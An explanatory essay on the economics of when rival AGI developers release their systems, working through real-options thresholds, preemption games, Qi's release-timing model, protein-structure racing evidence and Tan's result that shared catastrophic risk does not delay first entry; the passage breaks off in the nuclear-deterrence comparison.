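# When Competing AGI Developers Enter the Market and When They Keep Researching

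## When a single developer should stop research and enter the market

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people. A company or state trying to build one must decide when to stop improving the system and release it. Entry means releasing a system for sale or use outside the developer, for example as a paid service or as a file that anyone can download. Economic models of AGI often call this deployment.

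Market entry is much harder to reverse than internal use. A developer can run a system in-house for months, to write code or speed up research, without giving outsiders access. If the system misbehaves or a better one comes along, the developer can switch it off without anyone else's agreement. A company can close a paid service, but by then customers have built their own products on it and competitors have studied it. If the company released the system as a downloadable file, it can't recall the copies thousands of people have made. Withdrawing a system also doesn't repair any damage it has already caused.

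When two developers compete, the first to enter the market is the leader and the other is the follower. Each developer's earnings depend on what the other does, so neither can choose an entry date in isolation. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose one developer plans to release in June and the other in July. If each date is the best reply to the other, the two dates form an equilibrium, even if both developers would have preferred to wait another year.

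To measure what a rival changes, one first has to know what a developer would do with no rival at all.

### The value of waiting

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, showed that an investor who cannot undo a project may do better to wait, even when the project meets the business-school rule of being worth at least what it costs. Their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park. The government cannot restore the wetland after building the canal, but if it puts off building, it can still build next year. An investor who waits can still profit if the project gains value, or walk away if it loses value. The gain from keeping that choice open is the option value of waiting. An AGI developer that waits may know more about its market later, and may also have a better system.

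*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price moves to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stays there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100, so building it now yields an expected gain of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, its expected gain is $386 in today's money. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more, even though building now is also expected to be profitable.

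In practice a project's value moves all the time and not just once. The calculation then needs three numbers, and Pindyck's base case sets them as follows. The interest rate $r$ is 4%. The payout rate $\delta$ is also 4%; this is the yearly income, as a share of the project's value, that a firm forgoes while it waits. The volatility $\sigma$, the typical yearly swing in the project's value, is 20%. From these comes a number $\beta$, which sets how steeply the value of the option climbs as the project gains value:

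$$\beta = \frac12 - \frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2}-\frac12\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

Because $r$ and $\delta$ are equal, the expression for $\beta$ reduces to ½ + √(¼ + 2) = 2. The firm should invest once the project is worth $\beta/(\beta-1) = 2$ times its cost.

For example, suppose an AI system costs $10 billion to bring to market. When the system is worth $15 billion, entering immediately gains the developer $5 billion, but the option to enter later is worth about $5.6 billion, so the developer waits. When the system is worth $20 billion, entering immediately and keeping the option are both worth $10 billion, so the developer enters. The entry threshold, the value the system must reach before the developer enters, is therefore $20 billion.

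The threshold is sensitive to the inputs. Raising the volatility to 30% increases it to $27.6 billion, because there is more to learn by waiting. Raising the payout rate to 8% lowers it to $13.9 billion, because each year of delay costs more. Pindyck's formula works only if the project's value grows more slowly than the return investors require, a condition that matters for AI. If the value grew as fast, the firm would never invest, however valuable the project became.

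### Breakthroughs and backlashes

*Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) applies this theory to AGI. Its mathematics comes from *The Radical Innovation Investment Decision Refined* (Bilkic, Gries and Naudé, 2013), which models radical inventions in general. In the 2022 model, the developer can at any moment enter the market with the system it has, postpone entry and keep researching, or abandon the project because it no longer expects to make money, perhaps after hitting a technical dead end.

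The developer tracks the profit its current system would earn if released today. In Gries and Naudé's model, this potential profit changes in jumps of random size, which occur at random times at an average rate $\lambda_1$. Breakthroughs raise it, as the deep-learning results of 2006 did for the whole field, and backlashes lower it, as the Lighthill Report did in 1973 when it ended a phase of AI investment in Britain.

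Meanwhile the research bill mounts. If the developer spends $C$ a year and charges itself interest on past spending, the total by the date of entry $T$ is

$$I(T)=\int_0^T C\,e^{r(T-t)}\,dt=\frac{C}{r}\left(e^{rT}-1\right)$$

A developer that spends $1 billion a year at 4% interest has run up $5.5 billion after five years and $12.3 billion after ten.

After entry, profit goes on jumping. Customers may find uses that nobody had thought of, or a government may restrict the product. Write $g$ for the average yearly growth that these later shocks add to profit. A profit of $Y$ a year is then worth $Y/(r-g)$. At 4% interest, $1 billion a year is worth $25 billion if good and bad shocks cancel out, and $50 billion if they add 2% growth a year. Entry yields this value less $I(T)$, and the developer compares the result with the value of holding on. The comparison gives the profit level that triggers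 entry:

$$Y^*=\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,(r-g)\,I(T)$$

Dividing both sides by $r-g$ gives the old rule that the system must be worth $\beta/(\beta-1)$ times what it cost, except that $\beta$ now depends on the jumps during research. If $\beta$ is 2, $g$ is zero and the developer in the example has been spending for ten years, it enters when its system would earn about $0.98 billion a year.

How long will that take? For the answer Gries and Naudé borrow a result from Kou and Wang (2002), in *First Passage Times of a Jump Diffusion Process*, on how soon a randomly jumping quantity first reaches a given level:

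$$E(T)=\frac{1}{\bar u}\left[Y+\frac{\mu-\eta_1}{\eta_1\mu}\left(1-e^{-\mu Y}\right)\right],\qquad \bar u=\lambda_1\left(\frac{p}{\eta_1}-\frac{q}{\eta_2}\right)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the chances that a jump goes up or down, and $1/\eta_1$ and $1/\eta_2$ are the average sizes of upward and downward jumps, so $\bar u$ is the average speed of progress. The first term in the bracket is the distance to the bar, and dividing distance by speed gives time. The second term corrects for the last jump usually carrying profit past the bar, and $\mu$ is a constant that follows from the jump pattern. If backlashes offset breakthroughs on average, $\bar u$ is zero and the expected wait is infinite. Since the bar rises with $I(T)$, the expected entry date is when potential profit catches up with it.

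If the developer expects shocks after entry to be mostly good, more frequent or larger shocks raise $g$, lower the threshold for entry and bring entry forward. Gries and Naudé infer that, even without a rival, an imperfect and perhaps unsafe prototype may promise such commercial success that further research is no longer worthwhile.

More frequent or larger breakthroughs during research raise potential profit faster, which shortens the wait for any given bar, but they also make waiting more attractive, which lowers $\beta$ and raises the bar. Gries and Naudé state conditions under which entry comes earlier, but their derivation contains a sign error. In Kou and Wang's formula, a higher bar always takes longer to reach. Gries and Naudé's derivative has a minus sign where the formula gives a plus, and they then require a condition under which a higher bar would be reached sooner than a lower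 one. With the sign corrected, whether entry comes earlier depends on how far the developer still is from the bar.

Suppose, for example, that interest is 10%, the project's cost stays fixed, backlashes never happen, and a breakthrough adds about 9% to potential profit on average. (With jumps alone, the correction in the formula shrinks to the size of one average jump, and distances are in logarithms because jumps multiply profit.) With one breakthrough every two years, $\beta$ is 2 and the developer waits for twice the profit that would cover its cost. With seven breakthroughs in ten years, $\beta$ falls to 1.5 and it waits for three times that profit. The more frequent breakthroughs make a developer whose system already covers its cost enter slightly later, after about 20 years instead of 19, but one whose system earns a quarter of that enters earlier, after about 44 years instead of 52.

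*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models the same incentive to wait among firms that buy AI. Faster expected progress can make full adoption today less attractive than waiting, above all for a firm that cannot easily upgrade its installation to next year's model.

If the pace in the example rises slightly, past 1.1 breakthroughs a year, potential profit grows faster than the interest rate. There is then no threshold for entry, and the lone developer never enters. AI companies do not behave like this. One reason for the mismatch is that Bilkic and colleagues explicitly assume that research on the invention stops at entry, whereas AI companies sell one version while they train the next. A developer that can do so gives up far less by entering, so its true threshold is closer to cost than these formulas suggest.

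### Money already spent and money still to spend

A deeper fault in the threshold formula is that Gries and Naudé subtract $I(T)$, the developer's past research spending, from the value of entering but not from the value of waiting. In Pindyck's model, the firm pays the cost when it invests and can avoid it by not investing, so the cost belongs in the comparison. But the developer has already spent $I(T)$ whether it enters, waits or gives up, so that spending should not affect the choice.

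Between year five and year ten in the example above, the bar more than doubles, even if the market and the system's prospects have not changed. Two developers with identical systems and prospects would enter at different dates because one had spent more. A forward-looking firm would ignore past spending. Total cost matters to it only at the outset, when it has spent nothing and can still decline the whole programme. Later it should count the cost of the launch and the value of the option it gives up. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, treats that lost option as a cost of investing, as relevant as the direct outlay.

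Future research costs affect when a developer should stop. *Active Product Development* (Oliveros, 2025) models a developer that pays a running cost for as long as it keeps exploring. It can pay a fixed fee to return to its best earlier version, pay a larger fee to launch that version, or abandon the project for free without recovering its past spending. Early on, a bad enough setback makes the developer abandon the project. In the middle stage, it responds to setbacks by restarting from its best version. Once the product is good enough to sell, a run of setbacks makes the developer launch its best version, which a simple profit threshold would not predict.

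In the $10 billion case, the developer entered at $20 billion when there was no running cost. If keeping the project alive costs $200 million a year, the developer enters at about $14.6 billion and gives up below about $6.6 billion. At $400 million a year, these thresholds move to $12.6 billion and $7.9 billion. A running cost therefore lowers the entry threshold for a forward-looking developer, because waiting another year means paying that cost again, whereas in Gries and Naudé's formula it raises the threshold.

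### Who was supposed to build it

Gries and Naudé concluded in February 2022 that AGI would take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs. They expected that if anyone invented it, it would be a government, such as that of the United States or China, or a very large firm, such as Google or Alibaba. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri repeated the conclusion in a 2024 book chapter, *Investing in Artificial Intelligence*.

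As a forecast, it was perhaps half right. ChatGPT came out nine months after the 2022 paper, and private investors went on to put tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI and Anthropic, both small companies when the paper appeared. They now compete with Google at the front of the field, and no government agency does. Large corporations still mattered, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google supplied much of the money and computing power.

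The model gave this conclusion little support. Gries and Naudé put no figures into it for research costs or the frequency of breakthroughs, and without them the formula cannot show that the threshold is out of a private firm's reach. The formula also leaves out how these companies funded long research, with outside investors carrying the risk and early products bringing in revenue. Bilkic and colleagues had already ended their 2013 paper with nearly the same sentence, about radical innovation in general.

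Gries and Naudé forecast only a few players, and they thought this might make it easier than people feared to avoid an arms race that pushes an unsafe AGI onto the market.

### The missing rival

Their model cannot test that hope because it contains only one player. A competing AGI appears in it only as one of the things that can reduce profit, and Bilkic and colleagues likewise list a competitor's launch of a substitute among the downward jumps. McDonald and Siegel had already analyzed a case in which a project's value can drop to zero at a random moment, for instance because another innovator releases a better version. They found that this risk acts like a higher interest rate. In the $10 billion case (without running costs), an 8% annual chance of such a drop lowers the entry threshold from $20 billion to $15 billion, and a 20% chance lowers it to about $13.3 billion.

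This treats the rival's entry as an outside risk that doesn't respond to what the developer does. A real rival has its own threshold, and if it expects the first developer to move early, it may move earlier still. The developer therefore can't take the 8% as given, because it depends partly on the developer's own plans. Pindyck mentioned that a firm may have to invest quickly to preempt a competitor, but he built his models for firms that can wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead models two states racing to AGI. It finds their entry thresholds by comparing the leader's payoff with the follower's, and leaves the value of the option to wait for later work.

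## The view that a rival pulls entry forward

*Timing Options for a Startup with Early Termination and Competition Risks* (Leung and Li, 2017) showed that, for startups, an outside threat to a project makes its developer enter sooner and give up sooner when prospects turn bad. A rival that responds to the developer's own plans requires a different kind of model.

### Entering just before the rival

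In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. Each firm would like to wait until adoption pays best, but would also like to be first. If one firm is going to adopt in June, the other does better by adopting in late May, and then the first does better by adopting in early May. Economists call it preemption when a firm enters earlier than it otherwise would so that a rival does not enter first. With two firms, the undercutting ends at the date when the leader and the follower expect the same profit, which is the "rent equalization" of the title.

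The $10 billion case shows how far the undercutting can go. Suppose two developers can each pay $10 billion to bring an AI system to market, and that interest, payout rate and volatility are as before. Write $V$ for what the whole market would be worth, in billions of dollars, to a developer that had it to itself for good. A lone developer enters when $V$ reaches 20. If both enter, they split the market equally. The follower gets only half, so it waits until the whole market is worth $40 billion and its half is worth $20 billion. The expected profits from entering now as leader, $L$, and from entering later as follower, $F$, are then

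$$L(V)=V-10-20\left(\frac{V}{40}\right)^2,\qquad F(V)=10\left(\frac{V}{40}\right)^2$$

The leader pays $10 billion and gets the whole market, but loses a half worth $20 billion when the follower enters. The follower makes a profit of $10 billion at that point. The factor $(V/40)^2$ is the present value of a dollar received when the follower enters.

When the market is worth $20 billion, the leader expects $5 billion and the follower $2.5 billion. Neither developer will let the other go first, so each plans to enter a little sooner. Leading is still better than following at $15 billion ($2.2 billion versus $1.4 billion), but it is worse at $12 billion ($0.2 billion versus $0.9 billion). The first developer enters when the market is worth $13.3 billion, where leading and following are each worth $1.1 billion. This entry threshold is a third above cost, while the lone developer's was double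 the cost.

Early entry also reduces the rivals' expected profit. At a market value of $13.3 billion, a lone developer would hold an option worth $4.4 billion. The two rivals together expect $2.2 billion, so the fear of coming second halves the profit. Customers get the first system sooner but the second one later, when the market value reaches $40 billion. The argument doesn't determine which developer leads, since the two are identical.

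### Why the rival must be able to react

The undercutting in this example depends on the follower holding back once the leader has entered. Suppose both developers fixed their plans in advance, and one had committed to enter at $20 billion. If the other entered just before, it would have the market to itself for a moment and then share it. Half of $20 billion just covers the launch cost, so jumping ahead would earn nothing, while waiting to enter at $40 billion is worth $2.5 billion. So neither developer jumps ahead, and the first entry happens at the lone developer's threshold.

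Chevalier-Roignant, Huchzermeier and Trigeorgis (2010), in *Market-Entry Sequencing under Uncertainty*, proved that in a broad class of markets, firms that cannot respond to each other's moves enter one after another, each at the threshold it would choose if it ignored any firm that might enter later. Firms preempt each other when they can see a rival's entry and adjust. In this setting, the extra information can leave society worse off.

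AI developers certainly see each other's releases, but it's much less clear that a release makes the others wait. If a rival releases its own system within weeks, the leader gains only a few weeks alone in the market, which is little reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Tirole found that when the gain from preemption is small enough, firms can also settle on adopting a new technology together at a late date. The economist Helen Weeds later found a similar mutual delay in research races.

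If being first brings a lasting reward, such as a patent or customers who never switch, a developer gains by preempting its rival, even by a day, whether or not the rival then holds back.

### Uncertainty and the follower's share

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, firms know in advance how the value of the technology will develop. During the 1990s, Smets, Grenadier, and Huisman and Kort modeled the same contest in markets whose value changes at random. The $10 billion example uses a simple version of these models from Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook on investment.

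In these models a rival reduces the option value of waiting, because a developer that waits may lose the lead to the other. How much of that value remains depends on what the follower can expect to gain. Raising volatility from 20% to 30% added $7.6 billion to the lone developer's threshold, but it adds only $4.1 billion to the leader's, bringing it to $17.4 billion. Uncertainty still delays the first entry because it also makes the follower's position more valuable, which gives each developer less reason to hurry to be first.

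The follower's share, $S$, which was one half in the example, matters more. If the leader keeps 70% of the market after the second entry, so that $S$ is 0.3, the first developer enters at $10.8 billion. If the winner takes all, so that $S$ is zero, it enters at $10 billion, the cost of entry, at any level of volatility. The option to wait is then worth nothing, so the business-school rule that misleads a lone investor is correct.

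These models assume that each firm enters only once. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms that can keep adding capacity in a growing market. If demand is volatile enough, or the market grows almost as fast as the interest rate, the only equilibrium is for both firms to invest at the same time, on the date that is best for society. AI companies invest repeatedly, so the one-shot models may overstate how far a rival pulls entry forward.

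### Qi's model of AI release dates

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies Fudenberg and Tirole's argument to two AI developers. There is no uncertainty and no launch cost. Both start work at the same time, and the quality of a system depends only on how many years its developer has worked on it:

$$q(t)=1-e^{-\gamma t}$$

Quality $q(t)$ starts at zero, rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1, at a speed set by $\gamma$. A developer that releases at time $t$ earns $e^{-rt}q(t)$ times its market share, where $r$ is the discount rate, so waiting improves the product but delays income. The first to release gets a share $\alpha$ of more than half, and the follower gets the rest.

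A lone developer releases when another year of work would improve the system by no more than the discount rate. That happens at

$$t_M=\frac1\gamma\ln\left(\frac{\gamma+r}{r}\right)$$

With $\gamma=0.5$ and $r=0.1$, this is $2\ln 6$, or 3.58 years, by which time quality has reached 0.83. The present value of the income is then 0.582.

Now add the rival. Once one developer has released, the other has nobody left to fear. It takes the full 3.58 years and earns its smaller share of 0.582. The leader's release date $t^*$ is the one at which leading pays exactly as much:

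$$\alpha\,e^{-rt^*}q(t^*)=(1-\alpha)\,e^{-rt_M}q(t_M)$$

If the leader's share is 0.6, the follower earns 0.4 × 0.582 = 0.233. A leader earns the same by releasing after 1.14 years, at a quality of about 0.44. The table gives the result for other shares. Its last column is Qi's measure of the harm a release does to outsiders, $(1-q)^2$.

| Leader's share | First release (years) | Quality | Harm |
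|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 3.58 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.51 | 2.57 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 0.55 | 1.65 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 1.14 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.87 |

A market split of just 51 to 49 brings the release forward by a year, because income hardly changes around the lone developer's best release date. Releasing six months early reduces income by less than 1%, and releasing a year early reduces it by about 4%. A lead of two percentage points in market share is enough to make up for that 4% loss.

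Qi states that both developers release at $t^*$, but this violates the condition above. If both released after 1.14 years, each would get half the market and earn 0.194, and either could earn 0.233 instead by waiting and releasing second. So one developer releases after 1.14 years and the other after 3.58. In November 2025, xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released four frontier models within days of each other, which Qi counts as striking confirmation of simultaneous release. With the equilibrium corrected, however, the model predicts a gap of more than two years, so these releases are evidence against it.

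The leader's haste also comes partly from Qi's assumption that market shares depend only on the order of release. A follower with a system of quality 0.83 gets 40% of the customers, while a leader whose system stays at 0.44 keeps 60%. If customers moved to the better product, being first would be worth less and the leader would wait longer. On the other hand, in Qi's model, as in that of Bilkic and colleagues, research stops at release. A leader that could keep improving its system would release even sooner.

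A more basic problem for AGI is that Qi uses a single number for how useful and how safe a system is, which assumes that every year of development makes the system less harmful. This may be about right for a chatbot that gives wrong answers. But a more capable AGI could do more harm than a weaker one, and then a longer wait helps only if the developer spends the time on safety.

### Harm to outsiders and haste between rivals

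A developer in this model can release too early for two separate reasons. Others bear the harm, so it leaves the harm out of its calculation even when it has no competitor. If it has a competitor, it also hurries to be first. People who blame "the race" for an unsafe release often don't distinguish between these reasons.

Qi's figures can be used to separate the effect of a rival from the effect of ignoring harm. Suppose a social planner picks one release date for both developers, splits the market evenly and gives harm a weight of 1. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $r=0.1$, the planner's best date is 4.30 years. A lone developer releases at 3.58 years, about 0.7 years too soon, only because it ignores the harm. A rival brings the first release forward by another 2.4 years if the leader's share is 0.6. The pattern is the same in Qi's own example, which has faster progress ($\gamma=1$) and a leader's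 share of 0.7. There, the planner releases at 2.64 years and a lone developer at 2.40, while the first release with a rival comes at 0.38.

The proportions depend on how much harm a bad system can do. If harm weighs ten times as much, the planner waits 5.8 years. The lone developer still releases on the same date as before, which is 2.2 years too early, almost as large a gap as the one the rival adds. When the possible harm is large, removing the competitor would still leave a developer that releases years too soon.

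The rival's effect looks worse when measured in welfare instead of years, because harm rises steeply as quality falls. The system the leader releases at 1.14 years is about eleven times as harmful as the one a lone developer would have released. At a harm weight of 1, the total benefit, net of harm, is 0.557 at the planner's date, 0.544 if both developers release at the lone developer's date, and 0.181 if one releases at 1.14 years and the other at 3.58. The rivals' haste to release before each other therefore accounts for about 96% of the loss relative to the planner's total, and still about 90% when harm is weighted ten times as heavily.

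In both calculations, developers lose nothing when a system does harm. A developer that would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else would weigh that loss in its own decision, whether or not it had a rival.

### Preemption in the laboratory

In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) had 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, play an investment game for money. A line on the screen showed the value of an opportunity. The value started at 50 points and jumped up or down by 3% five times a second, with a slight upward tendency. At every jump, the opportunity also had a 0.7% chance of vanishing in some sessions and a 0.3% chance in others. A student who pressed the space bar received the current value minus a private cost, which the computer had drawn at random between 50 and 80.

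The students played ten rounds alone, then 25 rounds in groups of three, with new groups each round, and then another ten rounds alone. In a group, only the first to invest earned anything, and nobody learned what the others had done until the round ended.

What should a sensible player do? Alone, a student with a cost of 50 should wait until the value reaches 75 if the opportunity is likely to vanish soon, and 90 if it is likely to last. With two rivals, the threshold should be no higher than

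$$\frac{2\times 50+80}{3}=60$$

The same reasoning applies in a sealed-bid auction. Holding out for more raises the profit from winning, but also raises the chance that somebody with a lower cost has already invested. Because costs are private, a student with a low cost can still hold out for some profit even though the winner takes all. In the $10 billion case, the two developers had the same cost and both knew it, so a winner-take-all market left no margin.

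Students invested at a median value of about 80 or 87 when they played alone, depending on the session, and about 66 or 67 in groups of three. The odds of the opportunity vanishing changed what they did alone but made no detectable difference in groups, as the theory predicts. The student with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time. Anderson and colleagues concluded in the version published in 2010 that competition "drastically lowers the value at which investment occurs".

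The students did not always follow the theory. Playing alone, they mostly invested well below the best threshold, which for an average cost of 65 would have been 97.5 or 117. Because they already invested too early without a rival, rivalry lowered entry values by less than predicted. In groups, they should have accepted a smaller margin over cost when their cost was high, but many seem to have added roughly the same margin to any cost. That margin started at about 7 or 8 points and shrank by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round as practice made them hastier.

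This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the same people faced the same kind of opportunity with and without rivals, and the solo rounds at the end gave similar, though noisier, results to those at the start. It is much weaker evidence for the size of the effect among AI developers. The experiment had a winner-take-all prize, whereas AI customers may well divide their business. Investing too early cost the student a few cents and hurt nobody else. The players were also anonymous and changed groups every round, so they could neither agree to wait nor punish someone who broke an agreement. The few leading AI companies know one another and compete in the same market year after year.

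### Rushed protein structures

The best evidence on professionals with careers at stake comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which researchers submit each structure they solve. The archive scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data, and the researchers can't manipulate the scores. It also records when they collected their data and when they submitted the result. The archive therefore provides both an objective measure of quality and a measure of how long the team took, which are hard to find together in any industry.

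Hill and Stein's model is close to Qi's. Quality grows with the time a scientist spends on a project, and the first to publish gets more credit than the second. But the scientists can't see each other's progress. They hurry because somebody else might be working on the same protein, and they hurry more when the difference in credit is large or a competitor is likely. Important proteins attract more competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will do their worst work on the most important ones.

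To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each structure could expect from facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They had 20,434 structures, about four fifths of them from ordinary university and industry teams. Among these teams, they compared projects near the top of the range of scientific promise (the 90th percentile) with projects near the bottom (the 10th):

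- The promising projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to end up in a race between teams, up from about 6%.
- Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, on a typical span of 1.8 years.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Any extra difficulty in solving important proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap. When Hill and Stein controlled for the size and complexity of the molecule, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. Most of it also remained when they compared projects by the same lead scientist, though the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

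Hill and Stein then looked at structural-genomics consortia, which have less reason to race. These groups receive public money to fill gaps in the known protein structures, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. The quality of their work fell less steeply on more promising proteins than other teams' did, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. The consortia also seem to have spent slightly longer on those proteins, while other teams spent less time on them. Despite facing less rivalry, the consortia were faster overall by more than a year, partly because they usually didn't write a paper before submitting a structure. In a separate survey experiment covering several sciences, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who thought the competition was fierce worked faster and ran fewer quality checks.

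None of these tests is conclusive on its own, since nobody assigned proteins to scientists at random, but together they make the pattern hard to explain without rivalry. An earlier study of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish. The winners got more attention, but the races were far from winner-take-all. A moderate advantage was apparently enough to make careful people cut corners, as a modest difference in market share does in Qi's model.

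The 0.7 standard deviations and the two and a half months are not reliable estimates for AGI. A laboratory decides when to publish one structure, and it doesn't have to run a service afterwards or answer for what customers do with it. The difference in speed is also small compared with the years that Qi's formula takes off a release date. Structural biologists compete largely in secret, whereas AI companies announce products and study each other's. This openness could make AI companies more or less hasty, depending on what they learn about their rivals.

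Hill and Stein also found that later teams redid many of the poor, hasty structures and recovered most of the lost quality. Redoing a typical structure costs about $120,000, because it usually takes an entirely new experiment, and they estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. An AI company can patch a faulty product for less, but a patch doesn't help people the first version has already harmed.

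## The view that even a catastrophe for all will not slow the race

Tan (2025) argued in *The Suicide Region* that the size of an AGI catastrophe has no effect on when the first rival developer enters the market, even though the catastrophe could kill or ruin the people who released the system along with everyone else.

Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, had the United States and China in mind, but the algebra applies equally well to two companies. The May 2026 revision, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds a comparison with what would be best for both players together.

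### The loss that drops out

Suppose AGI is worth $V$ and costs $I$ to release. With probability $\pi$ the system is safe, and then the leader gets the share $1-S$ of its value and the follower gets $S$. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, and each of them loses $D$, whoever released the system. The expected payoffs of the leader and the follower are

$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

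The game ends with the first release, so the follower never pays $I$. The safety probability, $\pi=1-e^{-\lambda\tau}$, rises with $\tau$, the years the leader spends on research before release, and with $\lambda$, the speed of learning.

As in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the first entry comes when leading is worth exactly as much as following:

$$(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The expected loss from catastrophe, $(1-\pi)D$, appears on both sides. Adding it to both sides leaves

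$$(1-S)\pi V-I=S\pi V$$

Moving the terms with $V$ to the left gives $(1-2S)\pi V=I$, and so the preemption threshold is

$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

The value at which the first developer enters no longer depends on $D$, the harm from the catastrophe. It would be the same if the catastrophe were a thousand times as bad, because staying out of the market doesn't protect anyone from the rival's system.

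A developer with no rival would compare entering with leaving AGI unreleased, which is worth zero. Setting $L$ to zero gives the break-even threshold, which Tan calls the survival threshold:

$$V_S=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}$$

The loss from a catastrophe, $D$, still counts in the break-even value. Suppose a launch costs 1, the probability of safety is 0.9, each player loses 10 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes all. The first developer then enters when AGI is worth 1/0.9 = 1.11, but breaks even only when it is worth 2/0.9 = 2.22. If the launch costs $10 billion and each player would lose $100 billion in a catastrophe, the developer enters at $11.1 billion and breaks even at $22.2 billion.

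A developer will enter at an expected loss if it expects to lose more by following. Suppose both developers expect AGI to be worth 3 eventually. At that value, leading earns 0.7 and following loses 1, so one of them will certainly enter. The rivals then undercut each other as before, continuing below the break-even threshold. At a value of 2, for example, the leader loses 0.2, which is still better than losing 1. The undercutting ends at 1.11, where the leader and the follower both expect to lose 1.

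A 10% chance of catastrophe is not an extreme assumption. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) collects estimates circulating in September 2026 of the chance that AI destroys humanity: 10% from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, 10–20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Elon Musk, and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Gunitsky warns that these numbers express personal confidence and don't measure anything. The example's value for $D$ is unrealistically low, since the harm from a catastrophe on that scale would far exceed the value of ten launches.

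### The gap between entering and breaking even

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Inside it, a developer enters to keep its rival from going first, even though it expects to lose by entering.

Even the break-even threshold is too low for the two players taken together. The planner in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds up their payoffs. The follower's share drops out, because it only divides the prize, but the catastrophe counts twice, because each player loses $D$:

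$$L+F=\pi V-2(1-\pi)D-I$$

The total is positive once $V$ exceeds

$$V_{social}=\frac{I+2(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

In the example, this threshold is 3.33. A developer that waited only until 2.22 would be counting its own loss but not its rival's. The table shows how the three thresholds change as the catastrophe gets worse.

| Loss to each player | First entry | Break-even | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
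| 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 112 | 223 |

Each extra unit of $D$ adds $(1-\pi)/((1-S)\pi)$, or 0.11 in this case, to the break-even threshold and nothing to the entry threshold, so the gap between them widens. (Tan's proof subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order and loses a minus sign, but the conclusion is right.) Two identical developers still enter at the same value when $D$ is larger, so the race doesn't speed up, but their entry is a worse mistake.

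Tan's society consists of only two players, so the planner's figure is too low if anyone else would suffer. If eight other countries also stood to lose 10 each, the total loss would be 100 and the planner would wait until AGI was worth 12.2. But the planner also leaves out whatever customers and other countries would gain from a safe system.

Both versions of the paper misstate when the gap exists. The printed condition is

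$$D>\frac{\pi V(1-2S)-I}{1-\pi}$$

This can't be right, because it contains $V$, and neither threshold depends on $V$. At a value of 5 with $S$ at zero, it would require $D$ to exceed 35, yet the table has a gap at 10 and even at 1. What the inequality tests, if the winner takes all, is whether entering at that particular value would lose money. Requiring $V_P$ to be less than $V_S$ gives the correct condition:

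$$D>\frac{IS}{(1-2S)(1-\pi)}$$

Under winner-takes-all, the right-hand side is zero, so any positive $D$ opens the gap. If the follower keeps 30% of the prize, $D$ must exceed 7.5, which it does in the example, so the gap remains. If the follower keeps 40%, $D$ must exceed 20, which it does not, so the gap closes.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different model and also finds that firms race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value, provided the market is above a critical size.

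Tan sees the suicide region in recent history. The United States and China sped up their AI programmes in 2024 and 2025 as researchers' warnings grew louder, and in May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AGI safe. These events fit the model, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the people in charge thought catastrophe was unlikely or that the products of the time were too weak to cause one. Such people would have gone ahead even if $D$ hadn't cancelled out.

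### Why nuclear deterrence is different

Mutual destruction is supposed to have kept the Cold War cold, so why wouldn't it restrain two states racing to AGI? Tan writes the decision to launch a nuclear first strike in the same notation. $V$ is now the gain from a successful strike, $\pi$ is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them, and $D$ is the damage from retaliation. A state that doesn't strike survives, so waiting is worth about zero, and the threshold for striking is

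$$V_{nuclear}=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

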